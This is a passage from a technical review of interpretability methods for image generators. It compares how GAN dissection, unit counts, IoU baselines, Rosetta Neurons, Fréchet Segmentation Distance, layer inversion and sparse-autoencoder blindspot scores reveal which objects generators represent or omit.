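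The edits are weaker evidence about the original network than they may appear. He and colleagues edit the activity by adding the output of a map that they trained to produce the desired change, rather than the feature's own dictionary direction. A successful edit therefore shows that this layer can be made to produce a smile, using the chosen entry as a switch, but not that the model relies on that entry when it generates a smile on its own.

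This study included a diffusion model trained on LSUN's church images, and the published examples change the buildings' style to "Gothic" or "wooden". None of these studies compares diffusion models trained separately on different scene categories. Most examine text-to-image models trained on huge, mixed image collections. Their features show which objects these models can represent, but not how a diffusion model trained only on kitchens would differ from one trained only on churches.

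## Ranking represented objects and comparing datasets

To say that a generator represents sofas more strongly than lamps, a researcher has to give each object class a score. Dissection and intervention provide three candidates:

$$N_c = \#\{u : u \text{ has the label } c\} \qquad B_c = \max_u \mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} \qquad E_c = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_z[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}_z[s_c(x)]}$$

$N_c$ is the number of units in a layer that dissection labels with the class. $B_c$ is the IoU of the unit that best matches the class. $E_c$ is the share of the class's pixels that disappears when the researcher ablates a fixed number of units, such as 20, chosen for that class.

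### Why the scores give different orders

In one bedroom generator that Bau and colleagues dissected, more units matched windows than any other whole object, and beds came second. Ranking objects by the IoU of their best-matching unit would instead put beds (0.29) ahead of windows (0.26).

Unit counts and ablation results disagree more for curtains in conference rooms. The published chart for layer 4 of that generator lists 12 whole objects but no curtains or halves of curtains, so curtains have a count of zero. Yet when Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units chosen for curtains, most of the curtain pixels disappeared. Tables, which have the fourth-highest count among whole objects, mostly survived the same treatment. One possible reason is that dissection gives each unit only its best label, so a unit that helps to draw curtains may be counted as a window unit. The curtain units may also control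 curtains together while each matches them too weakly to pass the cut-off.

The number of units also depends on how varied an object is. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) describes six lamp units in a scene classifier, each for a different type of lamp. A rarer object that takes many forms could have more units than a common one that always looks the same. The best IoU avoids this problem, but it measures only one unit and is higher for objects whose shape suits a coarse grid. The causal effect is smaller if many units contribute redundantly, and it varies with the scene, as it did for windows.

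The number of units per class is the most practical score for comparing generators, because it uses the whole layer and needs no experiments beyond dissection. A class's rank is doubtful if it changes a lot under the other two scores. Some studies instead count the distinct classes that have at least one unit, as *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* does for classifiers with an IoU cut-off of 0.04. This measures how varied a layer's labels are, but it can't rank the classes because each one counts once.

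The number of units for an object also depends on whether units for its parts are included. Bau and colleagues report 65 sofa units in layer 4 of their living-room generator, but the axis of their chart for that layer ends at 24 units per class. The 65 must therefore combine units for whole sofas with units for their top, bottom, left and right halves, which the chart shows as separate bars. If only units for whole objects are counted, sofas rank third, behind ceilings and windows.

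### Four generators compared

Bau and colleagues used the number of units to compare Progressive GANs trained on four LSUN scene categories, always at layer 4. They used their usual cut-offs, an IoU above 0.05 and agreement on more than 75 percent of all pixels. The table gives the whole objects in the order of the bars in the published charts, which appears to run from most to fewest units:

| Scene category | Whole objects | Classes of object, part and material | Top of the axis |
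|---|---|---|---|
| Conference room | ceiling, wall, person, table, seat, floor, window, painting, monitor, chair, silver screen, swivel chair | 12, 27, 4 | 32 units |
| Dining room | ceiling, window, chair, table, sky, painting, chandelier, curtain, buffet, plate | 10, 29, 2 | 20 units |
| Kitchen | ceiling, floor, window, person, work surface, table | 6, 34, 2 | 27 units |
| Outdoor church | grass, tree, sky, door, road, window, step | 7, 13, 2 | 24 units |

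The individual bars in the charts are not numbered, but the value at the top of the axis is apparently the number of units in the largest class. That class may be a part or a material, so the 32 units in the conference-room chart do not necessarily belong to ceilings.

The labels clearly suit the scenes. Monitors and projection screens appear only for conference rooms, chandeliers only for dining rooms, and grass and trees only for churches. Bau and colleagues conclude that the units match objects common in each type of scene. The charts are rather weak evidence about frequency, because they show which objects have units but not how often those objects occur in the photographs.

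Some of the most characteristic objects are missing from the column of whole objects. The kitchen generator has no unit for a whole stove or cabinet, but has units for three halves of a stove and all four halves of a cabinet. For churches, the class "building" appears only as a top half and a left half. Ranking only whole objects would therefore put stoves, cabinets and church buildings at zero. Counting the halves as well corrects this, but favours objects that the generator draws in several pieces.

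People in conference rooms are one such object. Bau and colleagues found separate units for a person's head and body, and the chart has bars for whole people, torsos, and the top and bottom halves of people. One unit matches the bottom half with an IoU of 0.21. Separate units could be useful in these scenes because a table often hides the lower part of a seated person. These units would raise the merged count for people even if people were no more common than monitors.

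The names in the charts also depend on the segmentation model. On their project page, Bau and colleagues describe a unit that draws towers in the church generator and one for business suits in the conference-room generator, but neither name appears in the charts. The tower unit may be counted in the charts as the top of a building, and the suit unit as a torso.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

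Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two rankings in one number. If $d_c$ is the difference between the two ranks of class $c$, and there are $n$ classes without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_c d_c^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose that generator A trained mostly on bedrooms and generator B mostly on living rooms, and that dissection gives these invented counts:

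| Object class | Units in A | Share of A | Rank in A | Units in B | Share of B | Rank in B | $d_c^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 60 | 60% | 1 | 2 | 2% | 5 | 16 |
| Window | 20 | 20% | 2 | 25 | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Lamp | 10 | 10% | 3 | 12 | 10% | 4 | 1 |
| Table | 6 | 6% | 4 | 20 | 16% | 3 | 1 |
| Sofa | 4 | 4% | 5 | 65 | 52% | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 34, so $\rho = 1 - 204/120 = -0.70$. This is a strong negative correlation, but with only five classes it could be due to chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a correlation of −0.70 or lower with any given order, so two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this strongly about 12 percent of the time.

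The correlation also does not reflect the size of the differences. Lamps have almost the same share of the labelled units in both generators but drop from third to fourth place, which counts just as much as the move of tables from 6 to 16 percent. The shares are therefore worth reporting as well. Half the sum of their absolute differences is 0.59 here, so 59 percent of A's labelled units would need a different label for the shares to be equal.

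Beds and sofas account for nearly all of the disagreement. Without them, the ranks of the other three classes are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, and the correlation becomes +0.50. Both correlations are correct, but the one for all five classes compares the whole content of the two layers, while the one for three classes compares only how the generators rank the objects they share.

A class that occurs in only one dataset should be left out of the correlation and listed separately with its number of units. Identifying these classes requires checking the photographs. If a generator has no units for beds, that result reflects the generator and belongs in the ranking only if the photographs it was trained on contain beds.

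The comparison must also exclude classes that neither dataset contains. Adding five such classes to the example, each with zero units in both generators, raises the correlation from −0.70 to +0.77 because they all tie for last place in both rankings. The segmentation model for the four LSUN generators had 336 object classes, and most of them matched no unit in any of the charts. Including all 336 would make the rankings for almost any two scene generators look similar.

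The published charts allow a rough rank correlation between real generators. The conference-room and dining-room generators have 17 kinds of whole object between them but share only five: ceilings, windows, tables, chairs and paintings. If no bars are tied, the correlation for these five is 0.50. Conference rooms also have separate bars for "seat" and "swivel chair". Merging these with "chair" would lift chairs from fifth place to at least third, and if they were third, the correlation would be 0.60. The church generator shares only windows and sky with the dining-room generator, and only windows with the other two, which is too few objects for a useful rank correlation.

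### The advantage of large objects

All of these counts depend on IoU, which tends to be higher for large objects even if the unit has nothing to do with them. Let a unit's mask cover a share $m$ of all pixels and an object class a share $c$. If the two are unrelated, they overlap on about $mc$ of the pixels, and the expected score is roughly

$$\mathrm{IoU}_0 = \frac{mc}{m + c - mc}$$

An unrelated mask that covers 15 percent of the pixels would score 0.06/0.49, or about 0.12, on a class that covers 40 percent, such as walls. This is more than twice the cut-off of 0.05. On a class that covers 1 percent, such as lamps, a mask of the same size that contains every pixel of the object scores only 0.01/0.15, or about 0.07. An unrelated unit can therefore score higher on walls than a unit that is active on every lamp scores on lamps.

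Dissection reduces this bias by choosing a separate threshold for each class, which lets a unit's mask shrink for small objects, but it can't remove the bias because one position in an 8×8 feature map covers 1.6 percent of the image.

The 75 percent agreement rule excludes the unrelated wall mask, as it did the randomly placed sofa mask. But if a class covers 10 percent of the image, an unrelated mask covering 15 percent has an IoU of 0.064 with it and agrees on 78 percent of the pixels, so it passes both tests. The rule can also exclude real matches. A unit that is active on a quarter of the wall and nowhere else has an IoU of 0.25, yet agrees with the wall mask on only 70 percent of the pixels. This may be one reason the kitchen and dining-room charts contain halves of walls but no whole walls.

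A shuffled baseline gives a fairer comparison. The researcher pairs each unit's masks with the object masks of other, randomly chosen images and calculates the IoU again. Whatever remains does not depend on the unit following the object from image to image. Subtracting this chance score and rescaling gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_0}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_0}$$

The adjustment can reverse an order. The table compares the sofa unit invented earlier, which marked 15 percent of the pixels, with an invented lamp unit whose mask covers half of all lamp pixels:

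| | Sofa unit | Lamp unit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels that the object covers | 20% | 1% |
| Share of pixels that the unit marks | 15% | 1.5% |
| IoU | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| IoU expected by chance | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| Adjusted IoU | 0.22 | 0.25 |

For a ranking by number of units, the researcher can run the entire counting procedure, including the choice of the best label from hundreds of classes, on the shuffled pairs. This shows how many units each class would receive by chance. A class whose real count is no higher than its shuffled count should not be in the ranking.

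Ceilings are large and nearly always at the top of the picture, so a unit that is active along the top edge of every image matches them well even if it has nothing to do with ceilings. In the first layer of the living-room generator, only two units matched anything. Both matched the top half of ceilings, with IoUs of 0.10 and 0.07, and they could well be responding only to position. Shuffling the images can identify such a unit because its score hardly changes. But a unit that really draws ceilings also has a high baseline under shuffling, so its adjusted score may undervalue it. Shifting the masks by random amounts instead gives a baseline that corrects only for size. A class that does well against both baselines has a secure rank, but one that does well only against the size baseline may rank high because of the usual layout of a room.

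Ceilings rank first among whole objects in all three indoor generators compared. Without baselines, we can't tell how much of that lead comes from the networks and how much from the measure.

### Differences that do not come from the photographs

Two generators can also differ in their rankings after training on the same photographs. Bau and colleagues dissected three versions of the Progressive GAN for bedrooms. The baseline lacked two improvements by Karras and colleagues. The second version gave the discriminator a statistic on how much the images in a batch vary, which helps it detect when a generator's images are too alike. The third also rescaled the unit values at each position, as the generators in the four-category comparison presumably did.

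| | Baseline | With batch statistic | With batch statistic and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that match a class | 167 | 189 | 226 |
| Of these, units for whole objects | 74 | 55 | 82 |
| Units for parts | 84 | 128 | 128 |
| Units for materials | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Distinct classes | 24 | 34 | 33 |
| Whole objects, in order | ceiling, window, bed, floor, curtain, door | window, ceiling, floor, bed, painting, curtain, pillow, chest of drawers, cushion | window, bed, ceiling, floor, curtain, painting, pillow, water, cushion |
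| Best IoU for beds | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Distance from real images | 7.60 | 6.48 | 4.01 |

The batch statistic raised the number of distinct classes by more than 40 percent, although fewer units matched whole objects. Rescaling raised the number of matching units by 19 percent and left the number of classes almost unchanged. Someone who compared a bedroom generator of one version with a kitchen generator of another could easily mistake either effect for a difference between bedrooms and kitchens.

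The images also became more realistic from version to version. The last row gives the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the statistics of small patches (lower is better). Part of the increase in matching units may therefore come from the segmentation model, which labels realistic images more accurately. It still makes errors on the best version's images, where "water" in a bedroom is presumably a mistake.

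The rank correlations between these versions can be compared with those between scene categories. All three charts contain ceilings, windows, beds, floors and curtains. Over these five classes, the correlation between the baseline and the second version is 0.80, and for each of the other two pairs it is 0.70. Beds range from second to fourth place. The correlation between the last bedroom version and the living-room generator, over the five classes they share, is 0.60, and between conference rooms and dining rooms it is 0.50. With so few classes, these differences amount to a few swapped places. The order of the shared objects therefore varies almost as much between architectures as between scene categories.

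The charts differ more reliably in which characteristic objects they include. Beds appear in all three bedroom charts and in none of the charts for other scenes. The published comparison is therefore good evidence that the training photographs affect which objects have units, but weak evidence about the ranking of objects that several scene categories share.

The choice of layer and threshold matters in the same way. The chart for layer 4 of the kitchen generator has six whole objects, while Bau and colleagues give 19 for layer 5 in their later analysis, which also used a different threshold. Dissection also finds more matches as training proceeds, so a fair comparison needs generators at comparable stages of training, which are hard to define when the datasets differ in size. LSUN has about 24 times as many photographs of bedrooms as of outdoor churches. If both generators train for the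 same number of steps, the church generator trains on each of its photographs about 24 times as often as the bedroom generator. If both make the same number of passes through their photographs, the church generator trains for only about a twenty-fourth as many steps. Comparing several checkpoints of each generator would show whether the rankings have settled.

Training also begins with random weights, and a second run on the same photographs may distribute the objects over the units differently. The four-category comparison shows one generator for each category, so it can't separate this variation from the effect of the data. A sound design trains several generators per category, with the same architecture but different random seeds, and calculates

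$$\Delta = \bar\rho_{\text{same category}} - \bar\rho_{\text{different categories}}$$

where each $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation over all pairs of the given kind. The photographs have a detectable effect on the order if $\Delta$ is larger than it would be after assigning the generators to two groups at random. With three generators per category, there are only ten ways to divide the six into two equal groups, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance one time in ten. Four per category allow 35 divisions and bring this down to about 3 percent. Repeating the test with another architecture and at other checkpoints shows whether the result depends on those choices. A difference between two datasets counts as a finding about the data only if it is larger than the differences that seeds, architectures and checkpoints produce.

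### Matching units between models directly

Object names are a detour if the aim is to find out whether two networks have the same features. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a way to pair units without names or segmentation models. A GAN generates 1,600 images, and a network that takes images as input, such as a classifier, processes them. Every unit in either network then has a feature map for the same pictures. After enlarging the smaller map to the size of the other, the method calculates the correlation between unit $j$ of the GAN and unit $k$ of the other network over all images $i$ and positions $p$:

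$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i,p}(a_{ij}(p)-\bar a_j)(b_{ik}(p)-\bar b_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,p}(a_{ij}(p)-\bar a_j)^2\;\sum_{i,p}(b_{ik}(p)-\bar b_k)^2}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the activation values in the two networks, and a bar marks a unit's average. Two units form a pair only if each is among the other's five most strongly correlated units. This rule discards units that correlate moderately with everything. The procedure then merges GAN units that match one another under the same rule into one group, and typically finds about 50 groups for a set of models and images.

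Merging units with nearly identical maps is useful for rankings because they then count as one representation. The merged groups also include things that no list of objects contains, such as outlines, shading and skin tone. Someone must still look at pictures to name each group, and a few examples can mislead. One unit seemed to represent hats, but new images optimised to activate it showed that it represented the colour red.

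The method can't match two GANs directly, because there is no simple way to make them generate the same image. Comparing a kitchen generator with a church generator would require matching each to the same classifier. If a classifier unit matches a unit in both generators, the generators probably share a feature. If it matches a unit only in the kitchen generator, the feature may be specific to kitchens. This inference is weaker than a direct match because the two correlations come from different sets of images. A missing match may also mean only that the object rarely appears in one generator's images.

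Correlated units do not necessarily represent the same object either. *Rosetta Neurons* shows a picture of a dog with its mouth closed in which a GAN unit and its partner were both active where the tongue would normally be. Both units were apparently responding to the same context rather than to the tongue itself.

The method failed on diffusion models in 2023. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that the noisy image determines the result of each denoising step more than any single unit does, so that units mostly adjust what is already there. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) presented matched units from diffusion transformers and OpenCLIP models, which are trained on captioned images. The examples cover four pairs of models, the largest of which includes the diffusion transformer DiT-1.6B. At least some units in some diffusion models can therefore be matched. However,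 the models in each pair differ in task and architecture, and there is no equivalent comparison yet for diffusion models trained on separate scene categories.

A comparison can also start from properties of whole images instead of units. *Cross-GAN Auditing* (Olson, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares a reference GAN with a second GAN and sorts their attributes into common ones, novel ones that only the second has, and missing ones that only the reference has. Its examples are mostly faces, such as photographs of celebrities compared with cartoons. It also compares two variants of StyleGAN3 trained on the same dataset. Comparisons of scene generators need this kind of control for architecture.

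Olson and colleagues created a set of celebrity photographs without glasses, ties or smiles to test whether their method would identify these three attributes as missing. Researchers could test a ranking of scene objects in the same way. They would train one generator on all the kitchen photographs and another on only those without people, then check that the second generator has no units for people and that stoves and windows rank about the same in both.

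## Comparing the objects in generated images with those in the training data

A generator that has no units for people may have trained on photographs without people, or it may have failed to learn to represent the people in them. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare the objects in the generator's images with those in its training photographs. This comparison narrows down what the internal features could be, but it doesn't measure them because it uses only finished pictures.

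A generator whose images never include people may still be able to produce them. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that altering a diffusion model's internal activity can produce concepts that written prompts fail to produce. An object's absence from the generated images is therefore weaker evidence about what the network represents than its presence.

### Counting the pixels of each object class

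In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran the same segmentation model, with 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs. They measured the area that each class covers in every image and compared the averages for the two sets. Because the same model labels both sets, its usual errors affect both and partly cancel, but errors that occur only on unrealistic images, such as labeling part of a distorted bedroom as sky, do not.

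To summarise all the classes in one number, Bau and colleagues defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD). It has the same form as the FID but uses object areas instead of a classifier's features:

$$\mathrm{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_t$ lists the mean area of each class in the training photographs. The matrix $\Sigma_t$ contains the covariances of the class areas, which describe how much each class's area varies and which classes tend to appear together. The corresponding values for the generated images are $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$.

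For a single class with standard deviations $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_g$, the formula reduces to $(\mu_g-\mu_t)^2 + (\sigma_g-\sigma_t)^2$. The second term can be positive even when the means are equal. Suppose people cover 2 percent of the area in half the photographs and are absent from the other half, while they cover 1 percent of every generated image. Both means are 1 percent, but $\sigma_t$ is 1 and $\sigma_g$ is 0, so the FSD is 1.

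Because the formula squares differences in area, large classes dominate it. An invented comparison of church images, with two uncorrelated classes, shows the effect:

| | Sky | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean area in photographs | 30% | 1% |
| Mean area in generated images | 33% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation in photographs | 12 | 2 |
| Standard deviation in generated images | 12 | 0.4 |
| Contribution to the FSD | 9.0 | 3.4 |

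In this generator's images, people cover 90% less area than in the photographs and the sky covers only 10% more, but the sky contributes more to the FSD. A generator can therefore have a low FSD and still omit a small object completely. To find omissions, one has to divide each class's area in the generated images by its area in the photographs. Counting the images that contain the class also helps, because a shortage of pixels may mean fewer people or smaller ones.

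Two random samples of photographs from the same set also differ slightly. Bau and colleagues measured this difference to find out how much of a distance could be sampling noise:

| Comparison | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP and bedroom photographs | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN and bedroom photographs | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN and bedroom photographs | 22.6 |
| Two samples of bedroom photographs | 5.57 |
| Two samples of church photographs | 2.57 |

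For bedrooms, StyleGAN's FSD is about 4 times the noise level, the Progressive GAN's about 15 times and the WGAN-GP's about 77 times. The noise level for churches is less than half that for bedrooms, so FSDs for the two scene categories are not directly comparable. Bau and colleagues report their church generator's errors for each class, but no FSD.

Counts of rare classes are noisy even with 10,000 generated images. An object that occurs in one out of 1,000 photographs will appear in about 10 of the generated images, but the count often varies between 7 and 13 by chance alone, so a generator that draws the object seven times has not necessarily learned it badly.

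### Which objects the generators leave out

In the church images, people, cars and fences cover fewer pixels than in the photographs. On their project page, Bau and colleagues add palm trees and signboards to the list, and note that the generator draws too much earth, river and rock. They describe this as drawing simple things in place of complex objects. Other generators have different shortages:

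| Generator | Objects that cover too little area |
|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, churches | people, cars, fences, palm trees, signboards |
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | people, cushions, carpets, lamps, several types of furniture |
| Progressive GAN, kitchens | chairs, stove exhausts |
| Progressive GAN, living rooms | coffee tables, ottomans |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | beds, curtains, cushions |
| StyleGAN, bedrooms | doors, wardrobes, people |

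The three bedroom generators were trained on the same photographs, so the differences in which objects they draw too little must come from the networks or their training. For example, StyleGAN matches the photographs on beds, curtains and cushions, all of which WGAN-GP draws too little.

An object's frequency in the photographs does not fully explain the omissions either. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator leaves out people. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open.

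These shortages help interpret the dissection results. The chart for the Progressive GAN trained on churches has no units for people, cars, fences or signboards, which fits their scarcity in the generated images. This is only weak support, because the chart lists seven whole objects, so almost any other class would be missing too. For bedrooms, by contrast, the best of the dissected Progressive GANs had at least one unit for cushions, although the Progressive GAN in the output study drew too few of them. If the two generators are alike, an object can have a unit and still be too rare in the output.

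### Why a GAN can drop an object

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes two theoretical explanations for mode dropping. The first is that a discriminator of limited size cannot in general detect missing modes. For example, a photograph of a church without people is ordinary, so a discriminator that examines one image at a time has no basis for rejecting it, even if the generator never produces people.

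The second explanation is that GAN training may minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that averages over the generated images:

$$D(p_g \,\Vert\, p_{\text{data}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\left[\log\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\right]$$

Suppose that 30 percent of the church photographs show people, and that a generator reproduces the other 70 percent perfectly but never draws a person. Each kind of image it draws is then $1/0.7$ times as probable as it should be, so the reverse divergence, which averages over generated images, is $\log(1/0.7)$, or about 0.36. The forward divergence, which averages over the photographs, is infinite because the generator gives zero probability to 30 percent of them. The reverse divergence becomes infinite only if the generator draws something that never occurs in the data, such as a badly deformed person, so it penalizes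 leaving people out much less than drawing them badly.

A diffusion model's training averages the error over all the photographs, so each photograph with people counts as much as each one without. This should make the model less likely to leave people out entirely, though it may still generate them too rarely.

Some common quality scores fail to detect omissions. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) simulated mode dropping in generated images of handwritten digits by gradually replacing the digits 1 to 9 with extra zeros. The FID rose with each replacement. Standard precision and recall, which check only whether each kind of image can still occur, did not change until all the other digits had disappeared. Counting the images in each class would also show which digits were missing, which the FID does not.

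### Reconstructing single photographs

The pixel counts do not show what a generator draws where a person should be. It might draw a blur that the segmentation model fails to recognise, or no person at all. To find out, Bau and colleagues took photographs that contained people and searched for the closest images the generator could produce.

The obvious approach is to search for an input $z$ whose image $G(z)$ matches the photograph. This failed on the 15-layer Progressive GAN even for images that the generator had made itself, for which a perfect answer exists. Bau and colleagues therefore divided the generator into its early layers, $g_1$ to $g_n$, and the remaining layers, $G_f$, and searched for feature maps $r$ to feed into $G_f$. They call this layer inversion. Since $r$ can take values that the early layers never compute, $G_f$ can produce every image that $G$ can, and possibly more:

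$$\mathrm{range}(G) \subseteq \mathrm{range}(G_f)$$

If $G_f$ cannot draw the person in a photograph, neither can $G$. Even if $G_f$ reconstructs the person well, $G$ may not be able to, because the reconstruction could depend on feature maps that the early layers would never produce.

The search has three steps:

1. For each layer, train a small network $e_i$ to recover the layer's input from its output. Its training loss is $\lVert r_{i-1} - e_i(r_i)\rVert_1 + 0.01\,\lVert r_i - g_i(e_i(r_i))\rVert_1$, averaged over generated examples. The second term checks that running the layer again on the recovered input reproduces the output.
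2. Join these small networks into one network $E$ and train it further as a whole. It turns a photograph $x$ into a first guess, $z_0 = E(x)$.
3. Run the early layers on $z_0$, adding a small correction $\delta_i$ after each one, and adjust the corrections to minimise

$$\ell\big(x, G_f(r)\big) + \lambda\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2, \qquad r = \delta_n + g_n\big(\cdots\delta_2 + g_2(\delta_1 + g_1(z_0))\big)$$

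The loss $\ell$ compares images by their pixels and by the features that an image classifier computes from them. The penalty on the corrections keeps $r$ close to what the early layers would normally produce.

On 100 generated images, the full method recovered the layer 4 feature maps and the pixels with over 99 percent accuracy. Without the third step, the recovered feature maps had a 95.5 percent correlation with the true ones, but the reconstructed images differed visibly from the originals.

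When Bau and colleagues applied the method to photographs, the reconstructions showed plausible scenes that omitted large human figures, vehicles, signs and monuments, rather than blurring them or replacing them with noise. In one example, the parallel lines of a fence disappeared. Some churches kept their overall shape but lost their architectural style.

Bau and colleagues also used the generators to reconstruct photographs of kinds of places they weren't trained on. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet, and the church generator made indoor scenes resemble outdoor ones. These substitutions suggest that the later layers can preserve the position and shape of a large object while changing it into an object from the training category.

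Layer inversion reveals more about the network than pixel counts do, because it tests the layers after layer 4 directly. If those layers cannot draw a person from any feature maps close to the usual ones, layer 4 probably has no set of units that represents people. But the search may have missed feature maps that would work. The accuracy test used generated images, which rarely contain people, and $E$ was trained only on such images. A search that starts from a scene without people and penalises large corrections could easily miss a way to draw them. The reconstructions are strong evidence that the generator does not readily draw people, but they do not quite prove that it cannot.

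### Concepts that text-to-image models draw too rarely or too often

A list of 336 classes misses most of the kinds of things that text-to-image models draw. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel et al., 2025) instead uses 32,000 learned features to look for conceptual blindspots, which it defines as concepts that a model draws far less or far more often than they occur in natural images.

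They sampled 10,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion pairs from the web. They used a filtered version because the original release was no longer available, and kept only images that were still online. They then generated an image from each caption with each of four diffusion models trained on LAION-5B or data derived from it: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Kandinsky and PixArt.

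To compare the images, Bohacek and colleagues used DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to turn each image into 261 vectors. They then represented each vector with at most five of the 32,000 concepts in a sparse autoencoder, which they had trained on DINOv2's vectors for 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. These concepts come from DINOv2's activity, not the image generators', so they describe only the finished pictures, as the classes of a segmentation model do.

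Bohacek and colleagues required every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of vectors that DINOv2 had produced, so that the dictionary would vary less from one training run to the next. This makes it easier to apply one set of concepts to several models, though people still have to name the concepts by looking at examples. When they asked ChatGPT-4o to name a concept from a heatmap, it described a ring in the foreground instead of the wood texture that the heatmap marked. It gave the right answer after they masked the rest of the picture.

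### The score and its sign

Let $\xi_k(x)$ be the strength of concept $k$ in a photograph $x$, and $\xi_k(x')$ its strength in a generated image $x'$. The score is

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong on average in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. These cut-offs correspond to differences of about −2.2 and +2.2 between the averages.

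The paper calls $\xi_k$ an energy, a term from physics for a quantity that is low in probable states. It accordingly defines the probability of a concept in a set of images as proportional to $\exp(-\sum\xi_k)$, and gives a second formula for the score:

$$\delta(k) = \frac{p_k(\text{generated})}{p_k(\text{generated}) + p_k(\text{photographs})}$$

With the minus sign in the exponent, this equals $\sigma\big(\sum\xi_k(x) - \sum\xi_k(x')\big)$, which reverses the two terms of the first formula. One proof in the appendix also reverses them, while another keeps the first formula's order.

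In practice, $\xi_k$ is the autoencoder's activation, which is high when the concept is present. The first formula is then consistent with the results. If bird feeders have an average activation of 3.0 in photographs and 0.5 in generated images, the score is $\sigma(-2.5)$, or about 0.08, and the concept is suppressed. If the terms were reversed, the score would be 0.92 and the concept would appear exaggerated. Removing the minus sign from the exponent makes the two formulas agree, apart from the difference between sums and averages. The quantity $\xi_k$ is therefore best read as activation strength, despite the word "energy".

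The formula is also insensitive to changes in rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one photograph out of 1,000, with a strength of 10. Its average strength is 0.01, so even if it disappears from the generated images, its score falls only to 0.4975. Yet Bohacek and colleagues find some of the largest errors among rare concepts. Their appendix mentions a normalisation that the formula does not contain, and this may rescale the activations enough to explain the result.

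The cut-offs also depend on a "temperature", which Bohacek and colleagues set to 0.8 for the distribution of scores and 0.4 for the analysis of rare concepts. If they divided the difference by the temperature, as is usual, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of −1.76 in the first case and −0.88 in the second. The temperature affects how many concepts count as suppressed, but not their order.

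### Differences between the four models

Across all 32,000 concepts, the scores lean towards omission. Skewness measures whether a distribution has a longer tail on one side, and a negative value means that the longer tail is on the low side:

| Model | Skewness of the scores | Correlation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.40 | |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −0.54 | 0.82 |
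| PixArt | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Kandinsky | −0.23 | 0.46 |

All four values are negative, so each model has more extreme shortages than extreme excesses. But skewness does not measure the overall size of the errors, so these values do not show that Kandinsky is the most faithful of the four.

The two versions of Stable Diffusion have similar blind spots, which Bohacek and colleagues attribute to their similar design and training. The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 account for 67 percent of the variance in those of version 2.1 (the squared correlation), but only 17 percent for PixArt and 21 percent for Kandinsky. Since all four models learned from related data, much of what they omit seems to depend on the model. These correlations may be too high, because all four sets of scores use the same photographs. If the sample contains unusually many bird feeders, all four scores for bird feeders fall.

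Every model had a blindspot for white space on documents, but only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. The exaggerated concepts included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals, and Bohacek and colleagues found no clear case of only one model exaggerating a concept. The church GAN drew too few palm trees, but models in this study exaggerated them, so generators do not inherently avoid palm trees.

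Rare concepts had larger errors than common ones, especially among those the models suppressed. Bohacek and colleagues take this as a sign that many blindspots come from how unevenly concepts appear in the training data. But a rare concept's average is based on only a few images, so its score would vary more even if the model were perfect. Comparing two random samples of photographs, as Bau and colleagues did, would show how much of the pattern is noise.

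Fine-tuning after the initial training on photographs can also change a model's output. Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version fine-tuned by direct preference optimisation, which uses people's choices between images. The concepts in the fine-tuned version's images were typically closer to those in the matching photographs. A ranking of the objects in generated images may therefore reflect the human preferences used in fine-tuning as well as the training images.

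However, a small difference is not always a good sign. In some of the most closely matched pairs, the model had apparently reproduced a memorised template, such as the outline of a garment. Models can also draw individual concepts with the right frequency but combine them wrongly. Bohacek and colleagues found about as many combinations of concepts in the generated images as in the photographs, but many of the combinations were different.

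### Errors from captions and measuring models

The church GAN takes no prompts, but a text-to-image model does, so the ranking of objects in its output depends on the prompts used. A photograph of a kitchen may show a stove that its caption doesn't mention, and a model can follow that caption without generating a stove. Web captions are often product descriptions or other text that matches the picture poorly. Some of the apparent blindspots may therefore come from the captions.

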